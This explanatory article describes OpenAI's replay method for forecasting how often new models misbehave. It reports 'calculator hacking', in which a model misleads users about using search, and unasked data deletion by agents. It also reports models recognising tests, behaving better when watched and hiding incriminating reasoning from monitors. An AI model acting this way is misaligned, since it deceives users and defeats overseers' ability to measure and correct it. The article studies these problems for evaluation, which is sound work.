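The most careful test was the forecast for GPT-5.4. The team registered its predictions publicly before the release, revised them after the release using an improved method, and only then looked at the real rates. It later corrected two errors, and both corrections made replay look worse. The p-value comparing replay with the challenging prompts was 0.13 with the original predictions, 0.006 with the revised ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The team doesn't treat the last figure as confirmation, because it made the corrections after seeing the results.

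Replay was not significantly more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A team can't use this difference to decide when to trust replay, because it doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

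Even so, a forecast of no change is useless for a gate, because it assumes every candidate will fail as often as the current model. GPT-5.4 made false claims about its tools about 207 times in 100,000 replies, three times as often as GPT-5.2. Replay predicted 198, and the no-change forecast was 65.

### Calculator hacking

The largest error was in the opposite direction. It involved a behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1 and that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation and then acts as if it had searched for something. The arithmetic may be right, but the user is misled about where the answer came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning that the model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

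It was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and the automatic search in step 3 would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. That is encouraging, but the result covers only one fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI ran the search in hindsight.

For GPT-5.4, replay predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. Instead it rose to 35.2, about three times the earlier rate and 21 times the forecast. A gate that relied on the forecast would have wrongly recorded a large improvement.

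Williams and colleagues found the source of most of their large errors by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Because the model and the mix of requests stayed the same, a wrong rate had to come from a difference between the replay environment and the product. They suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. With a perfect environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

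OpenAI has since changed how it reports results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed the same conversations with both the old model and the new one and compared the two simulations, so that a flaw affecting both largely cancels out. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 System Card (2026)* also says OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method. For the fifth step to be meaningful, a team has to keep the old version of the method running until the results are in.

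### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder for agents. If the refund candidate replays the lamp conversation with access to the live payment system, it may send a real customer 64 dollars. If it has no payment system, the team can't see what it would have done. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files in a single task.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the simulator four aids:

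- the original conversation, so that an identical tool call can get an identical answer;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can safely run commands;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then saw the real and simulated continuations side by side and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had tuned the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so the 49.5% may overstate its realism. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated run in 42% of the comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% of those for Astra.

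Replay did better when checked against real use. It predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. It released the model anyway because the absolute rates were low.

### WildChat and outside checks

Few outsiders can get a company's private conversations, but WildChat is a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which model would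 misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that this substitute fails in the six categories most connected with agents, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat contains mostly short chats, and 3% of the chats in their sample consisted of a single greeting.

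They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations. But the judge was an OpenAI model, which might score other OpenAI models too highly. Switching to another OpenAI model as judge barely changed the order, but both judges could have the same bias.

OpenAI devised the method, graded the results with its own models and validated the forecasts only on its own products. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat comparisons, but to check a forecast they need to know how often the model misbehaves in real use. A proper replication would therefore need another company with its own records, or an auditor with access to such records. Related work at Nubank by Alcobaça and colleagues used simulated customers instead of replayed conversations, so it isn't a replication. It does support simulating the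 tools. The bank's tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls, and a batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes.

### Privacy and rare harms

Replay reuses messages that people wrote for another purpose. OpenAI took conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically and published only totals. It left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Replay therefore can't reveal failures that occur only in the excluded conversations, such as a candidate misreading attached invoices. The refund shop would also need its customers' permission to replay their conversations.

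Sample size is another limit. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. By the rule of three, a million replies without a given failure are consistent with a rate as high as 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that sends 100 million replies a day would have 300 failures a day.

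The search for new misbehaviour is less sensitive still. For GPT-5.4, it found nothing new in 700,000 conversations. Even if it detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times, that result rules out only behaviours that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations.

Replaying a larger sample of old conversations doesn't help with requests that nobody has made yet. If the candidate can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as arrange exchanges, few old conversations will contain attempts at it. A canary release would show how people use the new ability, but it exposes those people to the risk. For rare and serious harms, the shop still needs trap conversations, which a capable model may recognise.

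### Whether replay will stay realistic

Astra's results give some reason for doubt. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original conversations. Several models had produced the originals, so part of the gap may come from Astra's habits rather than the replay. OpenAI gives more weight to the 42.6% result from the side-by-side comparison, but that result measures how well another model can spot a simulation, not what Astra itself noticed.

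In that replay, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer such flags, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might. The same report finds that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there.

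Training could also make replay less useful. If a company trains its next model on the replayed conversations until the misbehaviour found in them disappears, the replay becomes another reused test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that building tests from misbehaviour caught in real use, then optimising against them, may favour models that reason about who is watching. OpenAI says it has become much more cautious about overfitting to tests built from real conversations, though it still thinks they are worth running. Training a model not to mention tests could be worse, because it may only teach the model to hide its reasoning about them.

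Replay has an advantage over a fixed suite because a team can keep drawing new conversations that the candidate hasn't trained on. The team can also check whether forecasts are repeatedly lower than the real rates, as they would be if the model behaved better in replay than in use. Faulty software would produce the same pattern, and it may explain the low calculator-hacking forecast. Recognition is an unlikely explanation for that forecast, because GPT-5.4 mentioned being in a test about equally rarely in both settings, 2.7 times per 100,000 replies in the forecast and 2.2 times in real use.
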